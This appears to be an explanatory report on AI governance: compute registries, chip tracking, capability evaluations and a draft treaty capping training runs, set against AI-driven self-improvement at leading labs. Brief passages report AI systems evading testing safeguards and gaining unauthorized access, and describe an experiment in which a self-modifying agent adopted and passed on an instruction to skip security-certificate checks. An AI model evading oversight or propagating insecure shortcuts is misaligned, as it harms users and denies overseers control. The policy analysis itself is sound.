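# International compute registries and mandatory capability evaluations as governance for AI self-improvement

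## What is proposed, and the AI self-improvement it is meant to govern

An international compute registry would officially record who owns the specialized chips that artificial intelligence runs on, where the chips are and, in some designs, who rents them and for what purpose. Mandatory capability evaluations would be legally required tests of what an AI model can do, carried out before a developer puts the model to certain uses. Policy researchers have proposed both as ways of governing AI self-improvement, the practice of using AI systems to build the more capable systems that replace them. No international compute registry exists. Developers already run capability evaluations, largely on terms they choose. The proposals come from separate authors who often disagree, and nobody has merged them into one plan.

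### Compute, and what counts as self-improvement

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers usually measure a training run's size by its total FLOP, which they estimate as C ≈ 6ND. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training, and each parameter requires about six operations per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

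An AI chip is a processor for this kind of work, such as a data-center GPU or Google's TPU. The commonly used Nvidia H100 performs a little under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the run in the example would occupy 10,000 H100s for about two and a half weeks, or roughly 4 million chip-hours. A regulator can measure the same quantity in operations or in chip-hours.

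"Recursive self-improvement" has a narrow and a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this sense in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It added that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider definition. It starts from a textbook description of a learning system, h = A(B, E), where E is the system's experience, B is its inductive bias (the preferences that guide which lesson it draws from that experience), and h is the behavior it learns. In conventional machine learning, people usually fix B in advance. Under the paper's definition, self-improvement becomes recursive when the system improves B by itself and also revises the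 procedure that updates B, so that the revised procedure shapes every later update. This can be the case even if people approve each step.

Policy debates mostly use a looser definition, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The choice of definition matters when drafting a rule, because a duty limited to Anthropic's narrow definition would have applied to nobody in 2026, while one based on the looser definition would have covered daily work at the leading companies.

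### One cycle

A self-improvement cycle starts when a developer gives its own staff a model it has trained. This step, called internal deployment, often comes well before any public release. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put the gap at weeks to months.

Staff then set the model to work on its successor. It writes software for the next training run and for the experiments that precede it. It helps choose those experiments, each a small training run or test that uses chip time, then runs them and reports which changes improved a trial model. It also produces training data for the next model by writing problems with worked solutions or grading answers. The developer uses the successful changes in a large training run, tests the result and deploys it internally. The new model takes over the work, and the cycle repeats. Pu and colleagues divide the loop into four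 stages: diagnosing a limitation, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them, and implementing the ones that pass.

OpenAI gave a partial example in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's own account, which Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* reproduces, researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release, propose fixes, and build tools that showed how the new model's behavior differed from that of earlier ones. People directed all of this work.

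The worry about such loops is their speed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if a developer can hand over a large share of its coding and experiments to AI, the next model arrives sooner and does still more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build another. Whether the loop speeds up in this way depends on what else limits research. Fist and Khan list a shortage of compute, diminishing returns to research effort, a lack of data, and the possibility that skill in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, will not carry over to messier work. They still think a sharp acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation.

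### How far this had gone by late 2026

AI developers supply most of the figures on how much of this work AI does. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Code volume is a weak measure of research progress, since a company can ship far more code without improving its models any faster.

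Anthropic's index of September 2026 bears more directly on AI self-improvement. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, and Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the August figure. However, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) notes that none of the work was rated fully autonomous. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

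There is also limited evidence on research judgment. Fist and Khan cite an Anthropic project in which Claude models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement. The human group, which had only two researchers and a similar five to seven days, achieved 23%.

None of these numbers measures how much AI progress itself has sped up. Anthropic sets a threshold for that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the test: a year must bring as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress, and does not meet the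 test.

Anthropic's position on this threshold changed within a few months. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document released with the model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of its October 26 stock-market filing, the company still had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

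METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside estimate on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw training data, compute figures, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

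Staff estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. The gap between 12 times and two times is a good reason not to treat self-reported productivity as a measure of progress.

The doubling is METR's best estimate for one company, and it has weaknesses. The benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders mostly cannot examine the basis for the estimate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*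 (2026) carries a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and defended the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

Five days later, Anthropic changed its finding. In a filing of November 10, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, but that the filing omits which future models Anthropic has in mind and how much acceleration it expects. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged it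 plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

### Why compute, and why tests beside it

Much of what goes into a self-improvement cycle is hard for outsiders to see, because algorithms, training data and the finished model are files that a company can copy, move or keep to itself. Chips are easier to track. They have serial numbers, need power and cooling, and in large quantities fill buildings that draw hundreds of megawatts. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the great majority, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest features. A government that wants to know who could train a very large model can therefore start by counting chips at a small number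 of places.

Compute also matters inside a company, because AI agents that do research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. One of the four minimum safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) is that frontier developers have robust tools to detect agents egregiously misusing the company's compute.

But a count of chips does not measure what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware, and AI systems doing AI research might find them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Released models are also a poor guide to progress. thezvi observes that someone who plots only Anthropic's public models can still argue that there was a single jump and the trend is otherwise unchanged, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

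Capability evaluations are structured tests of a model, run by its developer or an outside body. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, explains that they arose because new and possibly dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably as developers scale models up. Under the scheme the paper proposes, a developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain work, and other developers learn of it.

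Another reason to test every round of self-improvement is that a fault can pass from one model or agent to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on a system whose supervising agent could rewrite both a working agent and its own method of improvement. Researchers planted benchmark tasks that used untrusted security certificates. The supervising agent responded with a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

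### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The proposals gained a wider audience on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

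*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports an early tally of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. Together they made up about 4% of the three companies' combined staff, based on LinkedIn figures. xAI was conspicuously absent. The letter shows strong concern among senior researchers but gives little indication of what the other 96% of staff think.

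The letter asks for less than much of the comment on it suggested. The signatories warn that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not mention chips, registries, treaties or evaluations. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a jurisdiction, which leaves the choice of tools open. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, called the letter decent by the standards of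 2024 but complained that it understated the danger.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at more capable successors. Work on safety and security is exempt. He also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can watch the new one, so the company's word is the only evidence of a delay. The objection is fair and applies to any voluntary promise about internal deployment.

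### Five positions

Five positions have formed on what should replace such promises, and the letter endorses none of them. Supporters of an international register want governments to record AI chips, their owners and their locations in a shared system. Some versions would also record the customers who rent the chips. Advocates of a treaty want states to accept binding caps on AI development. Proponents of verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) want companies to report how they divide their compute among research, safety work and customers, and auditors to check those reports. Supporters of mandatory evaluations would require tests of a model before a developer uses it to work on its successor, and then tests of the successor. Opponents of binding international rules would leave AI development to national law, voluntary arrangements or the companies themselves.

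## The case for an international register of chips and their users

The simplest register shows governments who holds and rents large stocks of AI chips, without restricting who can get chips or what they train. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* treats this kind of monitoring as a separate policy from limiting access to compute or building rules into the hardware.

The practical argument for starting with a register is that any stricter policy would need the same information. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, which assesses a possible US register, predicts little harm to innovation because registration creates no restrictions of its own. It also predicts that a register would make later restrictions more feasible, including limits on the compute one organization may hold. Supporters of such limits will welcome this, but a company willing to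 accept only a register has reason to be wary.

### Which chips, and how to identify them

*OHGOOD* sets out a design for a register run by an international non-profit body, the "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database." The register would cover any chip that could feasibly do a significant part of the training of a high-risk model. Including borderline chips keeps coverage wide, and the body can easily remove a chip later but would struggle to trace one it had left out. Excluding them means fewer duties for industry and perhaps more willing members. Manufacturers may also design around the body's definition, much as Nvidia developed the H800 and H20 for China to fit within US export limits. Even a generous definition would affect few products. A register confined to high-end data-center AI chips would leave out 99.99974% of all semiconductor chips.

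Each chip needs an identifier from the moment it is made. Makers already tag advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, according to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, and fewer than two dozen plants in the world can produce such chips. The maker would send each number and details of the chip to the register. The article compares this with existing records of nuclear material, company shares and cars, and argues that it would take coordination and incentives but poses no difficult technical problem.

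But anyone can copy a serial number. *OHGOOD* therefore prefers chips that hold a secret cryptographic key in a tamper-resistant component. The maker would give the register a matching public key. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector tests the signature against the public key. A counterfeit with the right serial number fails because it cannot produce the signature. Separate security components cost under a dollar, compared with $40,000 or more for an AI chip, but this component would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because someone could swap out a separate one.

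Convergence Analysis is skeptical of such features, which it considers hard to implement and probably possible to bypass. *OHGOOD* proposes starting with ordinary serial numbers before such features are available. That seems sensible for a register intended first to record what large, law-abiding companies hold, but serial numbers are much less useful against an owner determined to hide chips.

### Sale, rental and destruction

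*OHGOOD* would have both parties confirm each chip sale, and the register would record the new owner within about seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters most, because a seller could otherwise keep the chips and claim to have sold them. The body would check each company's identity once, when the company opens an account. It would also require the names of the people who really control the company, so that a developer could not buy through shell companies.

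Some of the chips that can train AI models also run video games or render film. Once a chip was sold to a low-risk owner, such as a person buying one graphics card, the body running the register would stop tracking it but keep a record of the sale, such as the retailer's order number. If an AI developer later bought that chip second-hand, the developer would have to put it back on the register. Auditors would check large electronics retailers, where many chips would leave the register at once.

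Rentals need entries too, since the owner of a chip is often not its user. The cloud provider would report each rental within seven days of its start, include the end date if known, and correct the entry if the customer left early or stayed longer. Many rentals last only hours, so reporting would have to be nearly automatic. The customer could, for example, authorize the provider to file entries on the customer's account, much as people let one website act for them on another.

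A chip's last entry in the register records that it has been destroyed, lost or stolen. *OHGOOD* expects few large reports of this kind, because owners guard valuable hardware and usually sell old chips when they upgrade. Intelligence agencies are an exception, since they may destroy chips for security reasons. A company that reported thousands of chips destroyed could expect an investigation into whether it had diverted them.

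Access to the register is a separate choice. Under the strictest rule, each government would see only the chips on its own territory. Looser rules could let all member governments see the whole register, or let vetted researchers apply for access, as they do for census microdata. *OHGOOD* favors publishing everything by default. It argues that publication makes dangerous use harder to hide and builds trust, and it notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, publishes the locations of its members' reactors. It concedes that publication could backfire if a country learned how far behind it was and rushed to catch up.

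### Recording who rents the chips

A register that listed only chip owners would miss many AI developers. When *OHGOOD* appeared, OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Google and Amazon, so the entries for those chips would have named the cloud companies.

*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), deals with this more directly. It proposes a Global Compute Registry of large clusters, meaning groups of chips connected to work together. *OHGOOD* follows each chip from the factory, whereas CFG would have whoever possesses a cluster in a member state report its location and capacity, and any change of possession, especially a transfer to a country outside the scheme.

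The owner would also report every customer it gives access to, at home or abroad. Each report would contain the customer's verified identity and the type of use, such as whether the customer is training a general or a specialized model and what risks it foresees. CFG models this on the know-your-customer checks banks use to prevent money laundering. The registry would publish an annual report on the world's total compute and its expected growth. CFG does not say how large a cluster or rental must be before it has to be reported, and much of the cost depends on that threshold.

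To be useful to a regulator, a rental entry would also need to list the number of chips and the length of the rental, which together determine how much computation the customer could do. Verifying the customer is harder. If a cloud provider rents 2,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them out by the hour, the provider can truthfully name the reseller without knowing who is running the work. Each reseller in the chain would therefore have to check and report its own customers.

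A customer can also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several accounts. This is difficult for one large training run, because the chips constantly exchange data over a fast local network and a provider could notice that five supposedly unrelated customers were behaving like one. Separate experiments need no such connection, so an AI developer could spread hundreds of small trial runs across providers in several countries, and each provider would see a modest customer. Only a register that adds up rentals by the people who ultimately control each account could detect this, and it would have to include foreign providers. This is a good argument for an international register over separate national checks, particularly for AI self-improvement, where much of the work is experiments.

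### Following 10,000 chips

A batch of 10,000 H100-class chips costs $400 million at $40,000 each. The table traces such a batch from the factory to a foreign tenant, combining *OHGOOD*'s entries for each chip with CFG's requirements for clusters and customers.

| Event | Who reports it | What the register then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | 10,000 identifiers, the type of chip and the maker as first owner |
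| Sale to a company that builds servers | Both companies | The new owner, within seven days |
| Sale to a cloud provider | Both companies | The new owner and the people who control it |
| Installation | Cloud provider | The cluster's location and total capacity |
| 90-day rental to a foreign AI developer | Cloud provider, with the tenant's authorization | The tenant's verified identity, the type of use, and the start and end dates |
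| Tenant leaves or extends | Cloud provider | The corrected end date |
| 150 chips fail and are scrapped | Cloud provider | 150 identifiers marked as destroyed |

The rental entry lets a regulator estimate how much computation the tenant could run. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the compute needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The tenant's government could then ask whether the tenant had trained a model on that scale and tested it. If the tenant had declared only small experiments, the regulator would have reason to ask more questions.

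But the entry cannot show how the tenant used the chips. The tenant could spend the 90 days on one training run, on thousands of experiments or on AI agents writing code for its next model, and the number of chip-hours would be the same. CFG's "type of use" is the tenant's own description. With a seven-day filing deadline, the tenant could also complete about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations before any government learned that it had the chips.

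*OHGOOD* suggests a refundable deposit to keep the entries accurate. The maker would deposit perhaps 5% of each chip's cost, and the body would return it to the registered owner in five yearly installments. For this batch the deposit comes to $20 million, or $4 million a year. The cloud provider would have a reason to register its purchase, since it would otherwise lose the payments, and if an installment went unclaimed, the authorities would know to look for the last known owner. An advantage of the scheme is that only the few companies that make the chips need to agree to it. But the payment for each chip is $400 a year, about 1% of the price, which would encourage careful bookkeeping but would hardly deter a buyer with a strong reason to stay hidden.

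Inspectors could also check random samples. If 500 of the 10,000 chips had left the building, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time. If only 50 had left, the chance would fall to about 40%. Sampling from the register cannot find chips that nobody registered.

### Who would run it

Convergence Analysis looks at the quickest route, a register run by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. When the report appeared, before the 2024 election, Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the bureau could have registered new chips by dealing with only two or three vendors. Tracking those chips abroad would be harder. The United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them, and would have to threaten to cut them off from American suppliers. Convergence Analysis expects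 allies to object to this extension of American power and surveillance. The bureau was also short of money, which only Congress could supply.

An international body would answer the allies' objection. CFG proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium, founded with G7 support, that all countries could join as joint governors. CFG considers China's participation necessary. The consortium would begin by gathering data and developing standards for the use of compute, though CFG acknowledges that this could prepare for a later organization that controls access to it.

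*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most developed institutional plan, an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts with national rules under which companies would notify their government of the largest planned training runs, describe their security, report big data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The agency would harmonize these national systems and check that countries applied them. It would also promote access to AI and its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, to give countries without large AI companies a reason to join.

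Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would test models and share their methods, and international summits would turn common practice into standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and whether its security matched that policy. Remote checks on chips would come later, and inspections of data centers would come last. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

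Belfield's plan puts the chip registry in a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. He thinks a useful registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The agreement would eventually deny large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards. The registry is therefore a first step toward restrictions, and Belfield offers access to chips as the main reason to take part. He thinks an agency of US allies without China is the more likely outcome, because of mutual antagonism, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. China's absence would leave a serious gap in an international register used to track self-improvement.

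A less centralized system could follow the model of the nuclear treaties, under which each member state keeps its own records of nuclear material and sends the data to the IAEA. Each country would keep its own chip register in a common format, and an international agency would audit them. Governments would keep more control, which should make joining easier. But the agency would need to match entries across borders, or the 10,000 chips in the example could disappear from one country's list without ever appearing on another's.

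### The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

Governments have come closest to such an institution in a joint statement of September 21, 2026, launched by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says that AI systems have recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

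They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation," and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also want governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region. They call on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

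At launch the Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- the leaders of Norway, Finland (both president and prime minister), Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain;
- the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

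The list stayed open to other leaders. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. Of the five places that Belfield identifies as central to the supply of advanced chips (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), only the Netherlands signed at launch. A register could not easily start with the signatories, because most of the companies that would file the first entries are based elsewhere.

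Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative. The signatories did not directly call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Call is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, and governments would still have to negotiate both, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The text does not mention chips, compute or a register. A register would be one way to "enable verification," but the signatories have not endorsed one. They also ask for testing before deployment but do not say whether deployment includes a company's internal use of a model.

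Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws and hold developers liable. His objection applies fully to an inspectorate like Belfield's, but it matters less for a basic register, which a few governments could start from the records chip makers already keep.

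France later issued its own call, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on November 9. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked means of enforcement.

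### What governments have recorded before

The nearest precedent for a compute register is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the US federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second, or a little over 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and total capacity. The order also called for US cloud providers to report large training jobs for foreign customers.

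This was a much less detailed record than *OHGOOD* or CFG propose. It did not track individual chips, and the batch of 10,000 in the example would have reached only about a tenth of the cluster threshold. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Belfield, writing four months earlier, had treated it as the foundation for the next stages of his plan. The order shows that a government could define a reporting duty that affected only a handful of companies. Its revocation shows how easily a later president can undo a duty created by executive order, which is part of the case for establishing a register by statute or treaty.

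A model registry instead records who developed each AI model, how much compute went into training it, what tests found and where people may use it. The EU's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind by requiring developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk. The tenant in the example could pass that threshold in about a month.

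One entry in a model registry may cover thousands of copies of a model, and the registry depends on the developer to declare the model. In a chip register, the maker, seller and buyer can each confirm an entry, and the register can alert a government before training begins. A model registry includes test results, which a chip register lacks, but if it covered only public releases, it would miss a model that a company was using internally to build the next one. The two records would work best together, because a regulator could compare the compute a company declared for its models with the compute its chips could have supplied.

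### Surveillance, trade secrets and theft

Some critics see any comprehensive list of chips as the start of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers them by defending Plan A, under which the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips are. The post compares chip rules with the routine regulation of foods such as eggs and milk. The comparison is fair for factories and large data centers but less convincing for tenants, because a rental entry records who is computing and for what purpose. A high reporting threshold would mostly solve this problem, since few private individuals rent thousands of AI chips.

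Companies have a more specific worry about trade secrets. A rival could learn from the register when a developer was expanding, which cloud provider it used and roughly when its next large training run might start. Inspections could reveal more. In the 1990s, as Belfield recounts, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. He would therefore limit inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. For routine checks, he cites a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A late response suggests that a chip is being used for an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

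These measures protect the contents of a computation but not the register entry itself, and the full publication that *OHGOOD* favors would make that problem worse. The IAEA's public list of reactors is a poor guide because a reactor's location reveals little about its operator's commercial plans, while a large new chip rental may reveal a great deal. Publishing national totals and letting only governments see company entries would keep most of the benefit.

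Restricting access does not remove the risk of theft. A batch of 10,000 chips is worth $400 million. *OHGOOD* warns that even a register without locations could help thieves, who might match the date of a sale with public data on ships, aircraft and trains to work out when the chips were moving. Delaying publication and withholding details about vulnerable points in the supply chain would help. Precise locations are more dangerous because they could guide sabotage as well as theft, and governments will be reluctant to list secure facilities at all. *OHGOOD* suggests releasing such data only in aggregate or to trusted partners. A central database of every major AI site would still be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The less centralized design therefore has another advantage, because each government could hold the exact addresses of its own sites and open them to auditors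 on request.

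## The case for a treaty that caps AI development

A compute registry could show governments that a company had enough chips for a dangerous training run, but it would give them no power to stop the run. Supporters of a treaty want states to agree on limits to AI development and would use a registry to check that everyone keeps to them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a fifteen-article treaty to cap AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think this may take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, but does not predict, a less restrictive US–China deal called Plan A, which would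 slow development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Why self-improvement makes a cap urgent

Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems do AI research, the feedback loop could produce far more capable systems, including superintelligence, within months or a couple of years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Arms control is much slower. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

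A country's lead could therefore become overwhelming before diplomats had agreed on definitions. Kokotajlo fears that the first country to get superintelligence would gain so much power over its rivals that they might go to war to prevent it. A deal may also become less likely as the lead grows. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, argues that China would probably accept a joint slowdown partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same logic, a US government that expected to win outright would have less reason to offer a slowdown.

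A halt also becomes harder to verify as models improve. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can check fairly easily whether chips are training a new model. Checking that an existing model is not doing forbidden research is much harder, because inspectors would have to monitor what the model is working on. They therefore want the halt to begin before any model can automate much of AI development. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up research substantially. That judgment now looks outdated, because METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably need the more intrusive checks that the draft tries to avoid.

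### The limits on training

The draft treaty sorts training runs by total FLOP. Anyone may do a run below 10²² without reporting it. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the government responsible must notify the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, before training starts. It must also give the inspectorate access to all the training code and data, and estimate the compute the run will use. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The inspectorate can demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

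The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the inspectorate may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, which the treaty defines to include any further training of a model that predates it. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall those models, but they could stop people from making large changes to them.

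The cap is low by current standards. It is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a training run, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its compute, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

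### Declaring and moving the chips

Every member would have to declare each cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections or work on the same job. Few individuals own that many, and a cluster of exactly 16 would take two years to reach the banned level. The table gives the draft's estimates for clusters of different sizes and, from its appendix, the dates by which governments are expected to have registered them.

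| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

These times assume lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient chip use than the earlier example, in which 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach the cap. Either way, a large data center could break the treaty within days. A register that governments updated every few months would not be enough, so the draft adds continuous monitoring.

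The treaty's deadlines are inconsistent. Article V gives each country 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. The longer deadline is more believable, since Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Governments would look for them using sales records, power data, interviews and inspections.

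Large data centers could stay where they are if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into shared facilities but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The inspectorate would track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

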